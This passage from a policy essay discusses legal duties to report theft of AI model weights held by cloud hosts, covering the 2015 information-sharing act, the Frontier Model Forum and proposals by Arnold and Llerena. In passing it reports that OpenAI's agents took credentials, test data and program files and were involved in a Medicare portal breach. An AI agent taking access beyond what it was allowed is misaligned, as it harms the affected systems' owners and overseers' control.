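A host that wants to warn other companies, as well as the government, can rely on a different law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" if they follow its rules, which include first removing personal information unrelated to the threat. An indicator can include a description of the information an intruder took, if that is needed to describe the threat, so a host could tell the developer and other hosts of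 the same model which weight file the intruder took.

The Act does not require anyone to share anything. It also leaves existing contracts in force, so a host that has promised a customer confidentiality can't assume the Act releases it from that promise.

Congress has been slow to renew the Act for the long term. It has let the law lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and in early December 2026 a stopgap was keeping it in force until 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want to extend the protections through 2035 by adding them to the annual defence bill. One obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision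 on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the Act lapses again, information that companies have already shared under it stays protected, but new warnings between companies would not get the same protection. Reports to CISA under the 2002 law are unaffected. A lawyer advising a host on 12 December might approve a report to the government but hold back the warning to the developer's other hosts.

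Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the largest hosts, a warning through the Forum could reach many of the places where a leading model is stored, though it might not reach smaller hosts that aren't members. A developer may also hesitate to tell its closest competitors that it has lost its main asset. Antitrust law makes companies wary of exchanging information with rivals, but the 2015 Act exempts the sharing of threat information.

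These channels make it safer for a company to report an exposure, but they don't give it much reason to. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. For example, OpenAI's silence about the 2023 intrusion drew no public criticism for more than a year, but its disclosure in July 2026 led within three days to demands that it disclose more.

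### The case for reporting a theft before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena think the law should require reports of model theft even when the theft has harmed nobody. The state AI laws normally require a report only after a death or an injury, and by then, they argue, the government will often have learned of the event anyway. They also object that the existing conditions depend on facts that nobody has at the start. It may take an investigation to show whether an incident points to a greater risk, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

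The Hugging Face case supports them. The company's first statement didn't identify the model responsible, which was the most important fact, because only OpenAI could find that out. If Hugging Face had waited until it could explain the attack, OpenAI would have had less information to connect with its own alert.

Their argument is even stronger for weights, because a developer can't see what a thief does with a stolen copy. Police and intelligence agencies have a better chance of finding out, but they won't look for a stolen model they haven't been told about. The injury condition therefore lets the developer's duty to report depend on a fact that the government is better placed to discover.

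Theft is also easier to define than some of the other events in the state laws. Arnold and Llerena criticise those laws for relying on concepts such as deception, which depend on disputed judgements about what a model intended. A host that finds a weight file leaving its network can report the record of that transfer without interpreting it.

They would make broader reporting duties less burdensome. The law can cover many kinds of incident if reports are as brief as the state laws now require, and impose more burdensome demands only under narrow conditions. They would also let an agency revise the list of reportable events as it learns which ones matter, and give authorities powers to investigate, since nobody can predict every detail that a serious case will require.

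They also want more attention to unreleased models that developers use internally, which may be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. This matters for theft because the public may not know that such a model exists. If someone stole its weights, no customer could notice, and only the developer and its host could raise the alarm.

The laws this proposal would amend bind only developers, which may never hear about a theft of hosted weights. A reporting duty for hosted weights should therefore also bind the host, and require it to tell both the government and the owner of the file.

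Even then, the duty would have applied to only one of the four incidents above. The intruders at OpenAI in 2023 took ideas, and OpenAI's agents took credentials, test data and program files. Fireworks AI did lose weights, but they belonged to customers' unfinished models, which a law limited to the largest models would probably leave out. Covering incidents like the one at Hugging Face would require a broader law than a duty to report stolen weights.

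### The objections, and what a good design can do about them

Most of the objections to a reporting duty come from the debate over the critical infrastructure rule, which companies complained was too broad. Some apply to weights more strongly than others. None seems to be reason enough to reject a narrow duty, though each points to a drawback that such a duty would still have to some degree.

One objection is that the government would receive many reports of little value. This would happen if hosts had to report every exposure, because they often find misconfigured storage. The law could instead cover only closed weights, and require a report only when the host has good reason to believe that an outsider has copied or altered them. Such events should be rare. But a host with poor logs will seldom have good reason to believe this, so the law would also need a rule for when the host knows that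 someone got in but can't tell what they did. Requiring a report in that case would cause some false alarms, but that seems acceptable, since the alternative rewards hosts for keeping poor logs.

Defining which models count as valuable is harder. A threshold based on computing power is simple to apply, but it leaves out a small model trained on dangerous biological data. A threshold based on danger would cover that model, but it would reintroduce the kind of judgement that Arnold and Llerena want to keep out of a first report.

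Companies also object to filing the same facts several times, and another form for weights would add to the duplication. A better rule would have the host send one notice to one federal agency, probably CISA, which would pass it to the others. Some duplication would remain, because an SEC filing informs investors and has to be public, and a foreign regulator will not accept notice to the U.S. government as a substitute for its own.

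A single recipient is also a single point of failure. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal reached the right agency but took nine days to get to the officials who coordinate national cyber security. Arnold and Llerena similarly note that some state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. A report that stays in an office with little authority takes the company just as much effort but does the public little good. The law should therefore also set a deadline for the recipient to pass reports on, as the critical infrastructure statute does for CISA.

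A store of reports about AI companies' defences would attract the same people who steal weights. Keeping the first notice short is the most important protection against this. In the Monday case, the host could send a notice that afternoon with only the model's name, the region, the time of the transfer, a statement that someone seemed to have copied the file, and a telephone number. A spy who read it would learn nothing about how to get in. The host could report the cause of the intrusion after Tuesday's confirmation, and could keep the most sensitive details on its own systems and show them to investigators there.

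Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could also anonymise and aggregate their reports. This would work for statistics on attempted intrusions but is of limited use for a theft. Only a few companies have models that spies would want to steal, so readers could often guess which company it was, and other hosts can't check their copies of a model unless they know which model was stolen. The law can keep the report confidential, as the state AI laws do, but some people outside the company will still have to know which model was stolen.

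The last common objection is that a report can damage an investigation. An intruder who learns that the host has noticed may destroy evidence or hurry to copy more files, and writing to a regulator takes engineers away from fixing the vulnerability. Where reporting quickly would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice at first and a thorough report after the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. A confidential notice doesn't tip off the intruder the way a press release does, and it lets the police say early on whether the host should watch the intruder for a while before shutting them out.

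Notifying the developer can still conflict with an investigation. Investigators may want as few people as possible to know, especially if they suspect an employee of the developer, but the developer needs to know so it can protect its other copies. The law could let investigators delay notice to the developer for a few days if they give a written reason, while notice to the government goes ahead. Without a limit on the delay, the developer would still have no guarantee of being told.

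A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of old agent runs, and a company that expects a penalty for each discovery has a reason to skip that work. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and they propose minimum requirements for the assessment. The equivalent for hosted weights would be to require hosts to log every access to the weight files, keep the logs for a fixed period and review large transfers. This would cost hosts more than reporting would, and a skilled intruder may still delete the log entries.
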